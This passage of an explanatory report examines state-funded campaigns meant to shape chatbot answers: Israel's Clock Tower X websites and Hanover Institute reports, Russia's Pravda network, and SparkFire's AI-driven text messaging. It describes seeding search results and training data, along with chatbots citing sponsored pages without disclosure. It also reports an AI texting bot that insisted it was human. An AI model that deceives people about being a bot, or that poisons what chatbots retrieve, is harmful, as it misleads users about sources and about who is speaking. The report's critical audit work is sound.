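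### Did any chatbot learn from the pages?

In August, Common Dreams republished a Responsible Statecraft article that said Drop Site had found that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, "had been successfully trained on data from those websites". This claim goes well beyond the crawl counts, and the article gives no details of how Drop Site established it.

Counting the campaign's pages in Common Crawl can't establish whether a chatbot was trained on them, because the archive doesn't record which pages Microsoft or Google later used. The captures also date from 2026, too late for any model whose training data ends in 2025. A citation doesn't prove training either, since a chatbot can cite a page it has just found online.

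A better test would be to turn off web search and ask about something that appears almost nowhere except on the campaign's sites, such as Allyvia's claim that the United States is building a nuclear power plant in Israel for AI data centres. If a new model repeated the claim with its unusual details, and an older version of the same model did not, the new one would probably have learned it from Allyvia or from a page that copied it. Simply answering "yes" when asked about the claim would be weaker evidence, because models sometimes agree with a false suggestion in a question.

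Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who studies foreign influence, told The Guardian that getting into training data was "the more concerning and potentially more effective" method. A chatbot that repeats what it learned in training "won't even cite the sources", he said, so users can't check them. He is right that this would be harder to detect, but it is much less certain that it would be more effective. A page competes with billions of others in training, but sometimes with only a few in a web search.

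### The question that Perplexity answered "Yes"

Drop Site News got its best-known result by asking Perplexity, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity answered with one word, "Yes", and listed Allyvia as its top source. Drop Site reported that Copilot "similarly cited Parscale's websites".

The one-word answer would be poor even without the citation, because it leaves out the political dispute over whether closer military cooperation benefits the United States. Supporters point to shared intelligence and missile technology, while opponents point to the cost and the risk of being drawn into wars. Perplexity made the answer worse by relying on a website that Israel pays for, and YAC News noted that the answer did not disclose who had paid for the site.

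The result shows that a campaign website can reach the top of a chatbot's source list for a question that doesn't mention the site. That is more than Axios found when it borrowed a campaign site's wording. But the question suited Allyvia unusually well, because the site has an article called "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel" and Drop Site asked whether cooperation was "beneficial". Someone who asked whether military aid to Israel harms American interests might have got different sources and a different answer.

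A tester can unintentionally word a question in a way that favors one side. One remedy is to ask each question in several forms, such as whether the United States should increase, reduce or maintain military cooperation with Israel. Allyvia's reach would be narrow if it appeared only when the question was about increasing cooperation, but if it appeared for all three forms, Israel's material would also be reaching people who had shown no sympathy for its position.

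### How many tries does a test need?

A chatbot can give different sources each time someone asks it a question, so the number of tries matters a great deal. If it cites a campaign page in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing no citation in *n* independent tries is:

P(no citation) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Axios's single search couldn't rule out that ChatGPT cites the campaign's pages fairly often. If ChatGPT cited one in 10% of its answers to Axios's question, a single search would miss it 90% of the time, and ten searches would all miss it 35% of the time. It would take 29 searches to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

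The Washington Examiner's result is somewhat stronger. It reported that it "wasn't able to get" three chatbots to cite the sites, which suggests that its reporters were trying to provoke a citation. If so, the sites were not easy to bring up in those chatbots in March. But the Examiner didn't report how many prompts they tried.

Positive results can make citations seem more common than they are. If a chatbot cites the campaign in only 2% of its answers, a reporter who tries 50 different questions still has a 64% chance of finding at least one example. Accounts of Drop Site's study describe one answer from Perplexity in detail, which proves that such citations happen but not that they are common. The Wall Street Journal's phrase, as Ynet reported it, was "at times", which doesn't establish how common they are either. Common Dreams used "frequently" to describe citations that don't mention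 Israel's sponsorship, but that claim would need a count to support it.

Results also go out of date, partly because companies regularly replace the models, so a test from March may not describe later chatbots. News coverage changes results too, because a chatbot that searches for a campaign website may now find articles about Parscale as well as the site. This seemed to be happening with the Hanover Institute by August, when ChatGPT gave The Guardian links to the institute's reports along with a warning about its funding.

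### Who tells users that Israel is the sponsor?

Drop Site also tested whether chatbots would disclose a site's connection to the campaign. It asked five chatbots for the latest news from paxpoint.org, the site about Israel's pursuit of peace. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

The question named Paxpoint, so this test can't show how often ordinary users come across it. But it is a fair test of disclosure, and an easy one because the operation wasn't secret. Clock Tower X's filed copy of a Paxpoint page from March has the disclosure label.

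Perplexity and Copilot may have failed because of how software reads web pages. A search system often passes a chatbot only the passages that best match a question, and a sentence about the Justice Department doesn't closely match a request for news. Programs that extract text also tend to remove menus and footers, and the campaign's sites usually put the label in the footer. The same process could remove the label from training data, so a model would be trained on the article without the name of the government that paid for it.

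The three chatbots that mentioned Israel may have drawn on press coverage rather than the label, since several news organisations had written about Paxpoint by late July. If so, they might be less likely to identify the sponsor of a new site that reporters hadn't yet discovered.

Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Drop Site that the service cites and links to several sources so that people can read the originals and reach their own conclusions, Correio do Brasil reported. This is a weak defence, because many people use a chatbot to avoid reading the originals, and someone who sees the name "Allyvia" has no particular reason to suspect a government. When Perplexity gave Cleveland-Stout a similar answer about the Hanover Institute, he asked in comments to The Guardian how many people actually do that.

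### Have the pages changed an answer?

None of the tests in the table compared an answer with what the chatbot would have said without the campaign's pages. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" to Drop Site's question even in August 2025, before Clock Tower X had published anything. American governments of both parties have supported military cooperation with Israel for decades, and officials and research institutes have published much in favour of it.

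Perplexity's answer, "Yes", could have come from any source that favours cooperation, so it doesn't show whether Allyvia influenced it. A longer answer might have repeated an unusual phrase or a mistake from Allyvia. Allyvia's place at the top of the list shows that Perplexity treated it as relevant, but not that the answer was based on it.

A controlled test would give the same model the same question and search results, first with Allyvia's page and then with another page in its place. If the answers differed consistently over many repetitions, the difference would be the page's effect. Li and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled which state media articles a model received. Their results make it plausible that Parscale's pages sometimes change answers, especially when a chatbot finds few other sources.

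Drop Site goes further, saying in its headline that the campaign is "working". The article's opening attributes that judgement to disinformation experts who reviewed its chatbot questions and training-data analysis. One of the experts in the coverage is an executive at CheckFirst, a company that investigates online disinformation. CheckFirst worked on earlier investigations of the Pravda network with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that network's Russian propaganda in Common Crawl.

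The experts are right if "working" means that the campaign has got its pages into Common Crawl and some chatbots' citations. Those were among its aims, and the sites did not exist a year earlier. But the tests lack a comparison, and expert opinion can't substitute for one. Parscale's team has made a similar claim of success, which it has a commercial reason to make. Its agreement with the campaign's critics is not much reassurance, because critics also have reason to present the campaign as effective. A successful operation is a bigger story and a more urgent problem.

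### Have the answers changed anyone's mind?

There is even less evidence about the campaign's effect on readers. Cleveland-Stout believes that Parscale "is having success in influencing chatbots", but he told The Guardian that Israel's campaigns are "not changing the polls, which is what Israel actually cares about". The Guardian cited a February 2026 Gallup poll in which 36% of Americans sided with Israel and, for the first time, more sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis.

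Polls rule out a large shift in Israel's favour, but not a small effect. American opinion of Israel might have fallen slightly further without the websites, and the wars in Gaza and Iran would hide the difference. An experiment could measure any such effect by randomly showing people either a chatbot answer based partly on a campaign page or one based on other sources, then asking both groups about Israel.

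The number of people affected could be very small or quite large, depending on rates that nobody outside the AI companies can easily measure. Drop Site warns that "tens of millions of Americans" who use chatbots are increasingly likely to receive manipulated answers, but that figure is the potential audience. The table starts with 30 million users and narrows that number using invented rates for one month, assuming each person asks one question.

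| Step | Low example | High example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question about Israel | 10%, or 3 million people | 10%, or 3 million people |
| Get an answer that cites a campaign page | 2%, or 60,000 | 20%, or 600,000 |
| Get an answer that the page noticeably changed | 10%, or 6,000 | 50%, or 300,000 |
| Change their view of Israel | 5%, or 300 | 5%, or 15,000 |

The two examples differ fifty-fold only because they assume different rates for how often chatbots cite the pages and how often a cited page changes the answer. The published tests don't provide either rate. The examples also leave out any effect from training chatbots on the pages, which could change answers that have no citations.

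### What a fuller audit would need

Clock Tower X's filings make a systematic audit unusually practical because they include copies of the pages, so an auditor can find out what each one claimed and roughly when it appeared. Most influence operations leave no such record. The auditor could put claims from the filings to several chatbots. Lawfare describes a similar test, in which NewsGuard put false Russian claims to ten chatbots.

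Testing only for false claims would miss much of the campaign, because some of its articles are largely accurate but leave out important facts. A chatbot's answer about hunger in Gaza could contain no false sentence and still mislead by omitting the weeks when Israel let in no food. Auditors would therefore need to list in advance the facts a fair answer should include, preferably with help from people who disagree about the war.

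The missing baseline is harder to fix, because no one can now test the chatbots of August 2025 with that month's search results. Older models with web search turned off are a partial substitute for measuring the effects of training. To measure the effects of retrieval, an auditor can remove the campaign's pages from the search results and see how the answers change. The AI companies could do this much more thoroughly, because they know which pages their systems retrieved, including those the chatbots didn't cite.

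## Who else publishes material to shape chatbot answers?

Israel has at least one other project, separate from Parscale's, that seems to be aimed at chatbots. It is a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The site published 124 reports about Israel and antisemitism in nine days in August 2026. Piro, a New York media company with its own contract and foreign-agent registration, distributes the reports for Israel.

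Russia's Pravda network is older and much larger than either Israeli project. Researchers have also tested its effect on chatbots more thoroughly, but most of their figures don't apply to Parscale's websites.

### Who runs the Hanover Institute?

Hanover looks like a Washington think tank, but The Guardian found no sign that it exists as a legal entity anywhere. Wullman, summarising its investigation, wrote that Hanover lists no address, names no researchers and has terms of use governed by the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established", without naming the state. An unnamed founder traces the work to a childhood conversation with his grandmother's husband, who had survived Auschwitz.

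Piro is a real company, founded in 2010. Its co-founders, Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper, each own half of it, according to Piro, Inc.'s *Registration Statement* (2026). Politico first reported on Hanover on 14 August. Rosenberg, who produced the Spike Lee film *Inside Man*, told Politico that Piro's job was to put accurate facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel.

Piro's contract, like Parscale's, is with the German branch of Havas Media, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), Piro lists two Israeli officials as its contacts. One of them, Foreign Ministry chief of staff Eran Shayovich, is also Clock Tower X's contact. He is well placed to coordinate the two projects, but no published document shows that he does.

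### What did Israel order from Piro?

Reports give Hanover's cost as either $100,000 or $900,000, because Piro has two work orders. The larger one, dated 30 April 2026, is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and mentions neither Hanover nor chatbots. Its biggest item is $400,000 for video production, including crews, actors, locations and editing.

The smaller order fits Hanover much better. The Jerusalem Post described it as a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative" for the Foreign Ministry, payable in two monthly instalments. Politico linked more than a dozen Hanover articles to this order, in a passage that Malouf quotes in *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* If the whole $100,000 went on the first 124 reports, each cost about $800.

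Responsible Statecraft reported in *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* that Piro "has received" $900,000, but the filings don't establish this. Piro had reported no income from the project by 2 June, and a work order doesn't prove payment.

The Jerusalem Post dates the smaller order to 20 July, while 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* dates it to 20 June. July is more likely, because Piro told the Justice Department about the order on 29 July. A subcontractor, Hai Tran, had registered a week earlier as a "Digital Strategist" on a flat fee of $50,000, though the filings don't connect him specifically with Hanover.

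Some of Hanover's pages are dated earlier than that. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) mentions one from 26 June, and another in Piro's filings is dated 7 July. Piro may have started the work under the April order, or the pages may not have first gone online on the dates shown.

### What does Hanover tell readers about its funding?

Hanover originally claimed on its website to have no external funding, Porath reported. By mid-August it described itself as government-funded, and a notice at the bottom of its pages named Piro, Havas and LaPam. It also said that, because of this arrangement, it did not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral".

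The newer statement is much more candid, but part of it is hard to reconcile with the contract. According to NoonPost, Hanover claims on its funding page that the funder doesn't choose topics, review drafts or approve findings. Yet the July work order, as The Jerusalem Post described it, covers Israel and other subjects that the client and the ministry identify. The ministry may leave the details to Piro, but the contract gives it a say in what Piro writes about.

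Hanover also claims to file every report with the Justice Department. In the department's list, Piro's filings of material were numbered only up to 38 by 14 August, when the website had 124 reports. Piro made another 16 filings on 23 August. Piro may have combined several reports in one filing, but if it didn't, it missed FARA's 48-hour deadline for many of them.

### How can anyone tell that the reports are for chatbots?

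Clock Tower X's contract mentions influencing language models, but Piro's filings don't, as Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* noted. The case against Hanover therefore depends on how the website works and what its makers sell.

Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" or "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" The site also has an llms.txt file, which gives language models a simplified guide to the site. The file is evidence of what the site's builders wanted, but chatbots don't have to read it, so it may have had no effect.

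Politico found technical signs that Piro had used Res, a Seattle start-up that helps companies get AI systems to recommend them. A copy of Hanover's home page on Res's site became unavailable after Politico asked the company about it. Piro sells a similar service, "AI Story Optimization", which it advertises as content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Rosenberg promoted the service on LinkedIn the month before Hanover's burst of publishing.

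Together, these signs make it very likely that Piro was writing for chatbots, although people searching Google could also find the reports. Any one sign could have an innocent explanation, since many ordinary websites use questions as headlines.

Piro almost certainly used AI to write them, too. 404 Media ran three articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 others, chosen at random, with another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but these two flagged all 15 articles, and the output would have been hard to produce by hand. On 12 and 13 August alone, Hanover published 73 reports totalling almost 354,000 words. One person writing 2,000 words a day would need about six months to write that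 much.

### Are Hanover's reports accurate?

Hanover draws on a wider range of sources than the FactSignal and Innovascope articles on Parscale's websites. Its reports cite the World Bank, UN agencies, Amnesty International and the Palestinian statistics bureau, as well as Israel's army and Foreign Ministry. 404 Media found that the sources were real, although Hanover didn't link to them.

Some reports from the Hanover Institute for Public Policy contradict Israel's government. Netanyahu has blamed foreign donations for hostility to Israel at American universities, but one Hanover report called the evidence that such funding explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions". For another, *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), Piro put 20 questions about the Rothschild banking family to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. Piro reported that ChatGPT rejected the antisemitic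 conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit affirmed it about seven times for every time it didn't.

The slant is mostly in the framing. The Guardian found 20 reports that answered accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a final verdict. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with "zero trials and zero convictions" before turning to the International Criminal Court's warrants. The absence of a verdict is relevant, but courts take years to reach one, so by Hanover's test almost no war would involve war crimes while it was being fought. A person who asks whether an army is committing war crimes usually wants to know what it has done.

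Hanover also attributes figures on casualties and aid to "a party to the events" in 55 reports. It applies the phrase to both Israeli and Palestinian figures, which is fair, but the phrase can make a well-supported figure and a poorly supported one look equally doubtful.

Another problem is that one 2022 study of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German news outlets appears 454 times across 88 reports, or about five times per report. The study is weak evidence about antisemitism in the United States, which is Hanover's stated subject.

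### Have chatbots cited Hanover?

Four news organisations published tests in August 2026. None gave a rate.

| Tester | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Both cited Hanover in answer to neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism |
| The Jerusalem Post | Perplexity, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini didn't cite it; Grok used no sources |
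| Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | No citations |
| The Guardian | ChatGPT | Linked to Hanover's reports, with a warning about its funding |

Politico's result is the strongest because its questions were neutral and covered several subjects. The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity, "Is the IDF the most moral army?" That is nearly the title of a Hanover report, so Perplexity was unusually likely to cite the report.

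Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, asked similar questions and found nothing. It published that result a week after Politico's story, in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026). The chatbots may have changed in that week, or news articles about Hanover may have pushed its own pages down the search results. Chance could also explain the difference if each outlet asked only a few questions.

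Midlane also attributed the earlier positive tests to Piro, which would make them a contractor's claim about its own work. This seems to be a misreading, because Politico's article refers to tests by "PI", short for its newsletter Politico Influence, whose reporters had no stake in Piro's success.

Hanover's pages reached ChatGPT and Perplexity within about a week of the main burst of publishing. That is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found them through web searches.

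### How does Russia's Pravda network work?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that copy almost all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. Software translates and reposts the material in dozens of languages, on sites whose names suggest local news. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, later estimated that the network was publishing 3.6 million articles a year.

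The network has few readers. Its English site had only around a thousand visitors a month when NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked. Because the network published so much for so few readers, researchers suspected that it was writing for machines. They called the practice "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it. The suspicion is reasonable but not proven, because a cheap automated operation might keep publishing whether or not anyone reads it.

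NewsGuard's March 2025 audit made the network famous. NewsGuard put 15 false claims that the network had spread to ten chatbots, each in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

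One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network. He hadn't banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The question was worded as if the ban had happened, and few reliable outlets had a reason to write about a ban that didn't exist.

### Why did a second audit find so much less?

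A month later, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that only 5% of chatbot answers supported a false Russian claim. Many people took this as a refutation of NewsGuard. The two studies seem to contradict each other much less on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
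| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | About 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56, or 12% | 34, or 8% |

The studies' rates of false answers differ more than sixfold, but their rates of links to the network's pages are fairly close. So the results differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated the false claims, rather than in how often they retrieved the pages.

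The way the testers asked their questions probably explains much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers to innocent questions, 30% to leading questions and 60% to malicious requests. Its average would be 33%, more than three times the rate for innocent questions. NewsGuard's average is a fair measure of how chatbots handle all three kinds of prompt, but it overstates the risk to people who ask innocent questions.

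The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found this pattern when it tested four chatbots in July 2025. It asked 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources, a category much broader than the Pravda network. The share rose from about 11% for neutral questions to about a quarter for malicious ones.

The results also depend heavily on which claims were tested. NewsGuard chose 15, all from the Pravda network's own output. Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions included the widely debunked claims that produced no links to the network. Both studies used so few claims that replacing two or three could change the overall rate considerably, however many times the researchers repeated each question. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, some of which may have performed worse than the four in the later study.

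NewsGuard's figures don't show that the Pravda network caused the false answers. About a third of the 450 answers, or 150, were false, but only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 90 or so of the false answers had no such link. The chatbots may have learned those claims from the network in training, found them on other websites, or repeated the premise of a misleading question.

Both audits are more than a year old. DFRLab's 2026 study of Common Crawl doesn't give a newer figure for either rate, because it measured what was available for training rather than what chatbots told people.

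### Other governments and companies

China has put far more text into training data than either Russia or Israel is known to have. The best example is the 3.1 million documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-scripted news. But China's government was scripting news for its own citizens long before chatbots existed, and the study didn't show that it was trying to influence chatbots. A government can influence them unintentionally by controlling much of what is published in its language.

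The same week The Guardian published its Hanover investigation, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had set up a "research institute" supposedly based in Israel. Ynet's Hebrew edition called the method strikingly similar to Hanover's. Both operations imitated an academic body, but the Russians pretended to be in another country, while Piro named Israel's advertising agency at the bottom of each page. Ynet's account doesn't describe any attempt to get chatbots to cite the Russian institute.

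Most people who try to influence chatbots this way are selling something. In a Res case study summarised by NoonPost, the company published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity firm. Res claims that AI systems went from citing the firm on 14% of test questions to citing it on 75%. Res measured this itself and presumably chose one of its best cases. Pages about a specialised product also have few competitors, while pages about Gaza compete with thousands of others. Still, the sales pitch explains why a government might expect about a hundred reports to be enough.

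### How the three campaigns compare

| | Clock Tower X's websites | Hanover Institute | Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Israel's Foreign Ministry, through Havas | LaPam, through Havas and Piro | Kremlin-linked; exact control unclear |
| Disclosure | Registered under FARA; label on the pages | Registered under FARA; label on the pages, after an earlier claim of no outside funding | None |
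| Volume | At least 11 websites and hundreds of articles | 124 reports in the first nine days | About 150 websites and an estimated 3.6 million articles a year |
| Accuracy | Mixed: some largely accurate articles, serious omissions and some unsupported claims | Real sources, with framing that favours Israel | Many claims that fact-checkers have shown to be false |
| Measured presence in chatbot answers | Individual citations by Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini; no rate | Individual citations by ChatGPT and Perplexity; no rate | Links in 8% to 12% of answers to questions about its claims |

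Gemini is in the Clock Tower X column because of one further test by Drop Site News, which asked chatbots about the benefits of technological cooperation between the United States and Israel. NoonPost reported that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all used the campaign's sites in their answers.

Publishing more articles doesn't reliably lead to more chatbot citations. The Pravda network publishes more articles in an hour than Hanover did in its first nine days, yet most chatbot answers didn't link to it, even on questions about the network's own claims. Two major chatbots cited Hanover almost immediately, probably because each of its reports answered a common question directly, while most Pravda pages are copies of routine Russian news.

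### Do the Russian results apply to Parscale's websites?

The Russian case shows that a website can reach chatbots even if few people read it, and most of Parscale's sites would need to reach them this way. It also suggests looking for the sites' influence first in answers to narrow questions, where other sources are scarce, and then in answers to broad ones.

NewsGuard's 33% figure can't be used as an estimate for Parscale's websites. It is the rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods NewsGuard had chosen, often in reply to leading or malicious prompts, and much of Parscale's material is selective rather than false.

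The 5% figure doesn't apply to Israel's campaign either. Fact-checkers had debunked several of the Russian claims, so chatbots could find good evidence against them, but fact-checkers can't debunk an opinion such as Allyvia's argument that the alliance is good for Americans. AI companies also have an easier decision about the Pravda network, a covert operation exposed by a French government agency, than about advocacy that an American company has registered and labelled as the law requires.

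Hanover is a closer comparison because it has the same client, language, subject and intermediary, and reporters tested it in the same summer. Its results make it more plausible that Parscale's pages turn up in answers to ordinary questions about Israel. But Hanover wrote its headlines as users' questions from the start, while Clock Tower X's sites seem to have adopted that format only gradually, so Hanover's results can't establish how often Parscale's pages appear.

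## How does the campaign reach people by text message and through conservative media?

The campaign texts people directly and advertises with Salem Media, a company that many conservatives already listen to. Both methods can reach people who might never come across the campaign's websites, whether on their own or through a chatbot. Millions of Americans have received the texts, according to *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), a WBUR radio interview with a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the campaign.

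The texts began in November 2025. Each seems to come from a person with a name such as Emma, Sarah or John, who belongs to a group called "Partners in Peace" or "Friends for Peace". Responsible Statecraft, which first reported on them, documented dozens of examples from four phone numbers. The recipients lived in states including California, Florida, Texas and Wisconsin, and some of the texts were in Spanish.

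The first name caused confusion because the National Collegiate Honors Council, an American education group, already had a partnership called "Partners in Peace" with the Nobel Peace Center. The council received many calls about texts it had nothing to do with. In mid-December the senders changed their name to "Friends for Peace."

### How a conversation works

SparkFire, the company that manages the texts, calls its main service the "flywheel". As The Intercept describes it, AI sends someone a personalised message and then analyses the conversation that follows. SparkFire stores the data and uses it to choose what to send that person next.

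In January 2026, for example, "John" texted Jessica, a mother in Alabama, to say that Friends for Peace was gathering views on Israel and to ask for hers. She describes herself as "America First" and sceptical of the American relationship with Israel. When she hesitated, John offered a "listening ear".

They exchanged messages for three days. John argued that the alliance was about "mutual benefit and shared interests". When Jessica mentioned that she got much of her news from X, he replied that networks of accounts on the site were pretending to be civilians in Gaza. He told her to check her sources, but didn't name the government that was paying for his own messages. He also sent a video from Allies for Peace, the campaign's YouTube channel, that dismissed bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings as "all fabricated content". Some images from Gaza are fake, but the destruction and hunger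 there are extensively documented.

The link a person receives seems to depend on what they write. Nate, of Frisco, California, refused to talk until "Tom" explained where he got his information, and Tom sent him to Allyvia, one of the campaign's own websites. "Matt" asked another recipient, Chantel, where she got her news about Gaza. She named PBS and The Guardian, and described how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views. A short chat can therefore give SparkFire a person's opinion of Israel, news sources and family details.

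Nobody outside the campaign knows how it chose the phone numbers. Many, but not all, of the recipients Responsible Statecraft identified were sceptical of Israel. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that the campaign could be buying lists from data brokers, which sort people into categories for marketing. Some numbers may come from the campaign's websites, since the Allies for Peace sign-up page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June requires a phone number. But most of the websites have too few visitors to supply millions of numbers.

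### Is anyone real at the other end?

Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, received a text from Friends for Peace in June 2026. She noticed the conversation went in circles because each reply rephrased what she had just written. When she wrote that she didn't think she was talking to a real person, the sender tried to convince her that she was. Surdut said afterwards that she didn't want to talk to AI even for a cause she believed in, according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation.

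A SparkFire spokesperson told the Journal that human team members take part throughout the process and interact directly with recipients. This could be true. Software must send the millions of opening texts, but far fewer people will reply. If 100,000 people each needed ten replies, and each reply took an employee one minute, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working full-time for a year. SparkFire could afford that with its fees from the campaign.

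Iorio found that in some of the texts, the sender summarised the person's message and then added a question or comment that seemed to come from a prepared list. She thought the sender could be a fairly basic chatbot, or a person choosing from messages that software suggested. She considered neither a genuine conversation. If an employee approved a reply from "John" every minute, SparkFire would be right that employees are involved, but Jessica would still be wrong to think that someone called John was listening to her.

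Friends for Peace appears to be a name that Clock Tower X uses for its outreach. The Journal found no sign that it exists as a nonprofit organisation or a limited liability company. When the paper's reporters asked Parscale whether it was a real organisation, he replied by asking how they defined one. A genuine group can be unregistered, but it would normally have members or a leader, and no one has identified any.

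American politicians use similar technology. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots that text thousands of voters at once, imitating candidates and recording what each voter wants. These voters at least know which candidate the bot is promoting.

### Do the texts carry a disclosure label?

The opening text to Jessica named Friends for Peace and told her how to stop the messages, but it had no disclosure label and didn't mention Clock Tower X or Israel. In another conversation that Responsible Statecraft reviewed, the sender acknowledged being "supported by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". Surdut's experience suggests little had changed by June. She grew suspicious after she looked for the group's website and found none.

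A lawyer who specialises in FARA told Responsible Statecraft anonymously that if Clock Tower X is behind the messages, the texts should contain the label. The linked websites and videos do have one, which Clock Tower X could offer as a defence. But someone who reads John's arguments without opening a link won't see it.

The firm could also argue that a text asking for someone's opinion is a survey question rather than "informational material" under FARA. That argument might work for the opening message, but it is much harder to make about replies that promote the alliance or dismiss reports from Gaza.

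Clock Tower X labels its emails. One from 22 April 2026, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the Justice Department, promotes a video about Iran and has the full label in capital letters near the end. The label is only about 25 words long, and although a text has less room than an email, it could easily include "Paid for by the State of Israel" with a link to the rest.

FARA's requirement to file copies covers material meant for two or more people. A firm could argue that an AI reply written for Jessica alone falls outside it, in which case the public record might contain the opening questions but not the arguments that followed. FARA also doesn't require the sender to disclose that AI is writing.

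If the Justice Department objected, the anonymous lawyer expected it to start with a letter asking the firm to comply. Parscale didn't respond to Responsible Statecraft's questions about the texts.

### SparkFire's 45% conversion rate

SparkFire claims that its messaging had a conversion rate of 45%, but it is unclear whether the figure comes from the Israel campaign or from work for other clients. In marketing, a "conversion" is whatever action the client wants, such as clicking on a link, signing up for emails or agreeing with a statement. The 45% may therefore not measure persuasion, although The Intercept took it to suggest that the conversations had persuaded almost half of the recipients.

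Even if the percentage means that people expressed a better opinion of Israel, it probably refers only to those who replied, since SparkFire can't know the opinions of people who ignored the texts. Some who replied may have liked Israel already, and others may have agreed just to end the conversation. Only a randomised comparison with people who got no texts could measure persuasion.

This table shows how much difference that could make. It assumes that SparkFire texted five million people, 2% of them replied and the work cost $6 million. It also assumes that 35% of the people who replied would have given the same favourable answer without the conversation, and that 40% of the real effect lasted for a month. All of these numbers are invented except the 45% and the cost, which is about what SparkFire had received by May.

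| Measure | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Replied | 100,000 | $60 |
| "Converted", at 45% of those who replied | 45,000 | $133 |
| Changed their answer because of the conversation | 10,000 | $600 |
| Still held the new view a month later | 4,000 | $1,500 |

Under these assumptions, the conversations would have had a lasting effect on fewer than one in a thousand of the people SparkFire texted. A higher reply rate would raise that share, but a 45% conversion rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the campaign persuaded 45,000 people or almost none.

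### How far can AI conversations change political views?

SparkFire's basic idea is sound, because experiments have found that talking to AI can change political opinions. *The Impact*, a newsletter from the political consultancy MFStrategies, summarised two studies from late 2025. In those studies, short conversations with AI moved opinions by up to 10 points, more than traditional advertisements do, and models optimised for persuasion moved them by up to 25.

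In one of the studies, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The American figure is probably the better guide to Israel's campaign, because Americans had heard a lot about both candidates, as they have about Israel.

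In the other study, published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring messages to the individual made them very little more persuasive. The chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence. These findings count against the approach of SparkFire, which sells personalised messages and whose texts to Surdut mostly repeated her own words. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a company that trained its bots only to persuade could end up spreading more false claims.

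Neither study closely resembles the text campaign. The participants had agreed to take part and stayed for a whole conversation, whereas most people who get a text from a stranger probably delete it. Those who do reply may be suspicious. Many of the comments under one of the campaign's videos came from people who had received the link by text, and the top comment called the message a "scam text". A message that annoys people could even make them like Israel less, and a conversion rate wouldn't show that.

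Even if the texts persuade few people, they may help Israel measure American opinion. Clock Tower X's contract requires monthly reports on how different groups of Americans feel about Israel, and Responsible Statecraft thought the texting could be connected with them. But people who answer political texts from strangers are unusual, so an ordinary opinion poll would be more reliable and cost far less.

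### Salem Media

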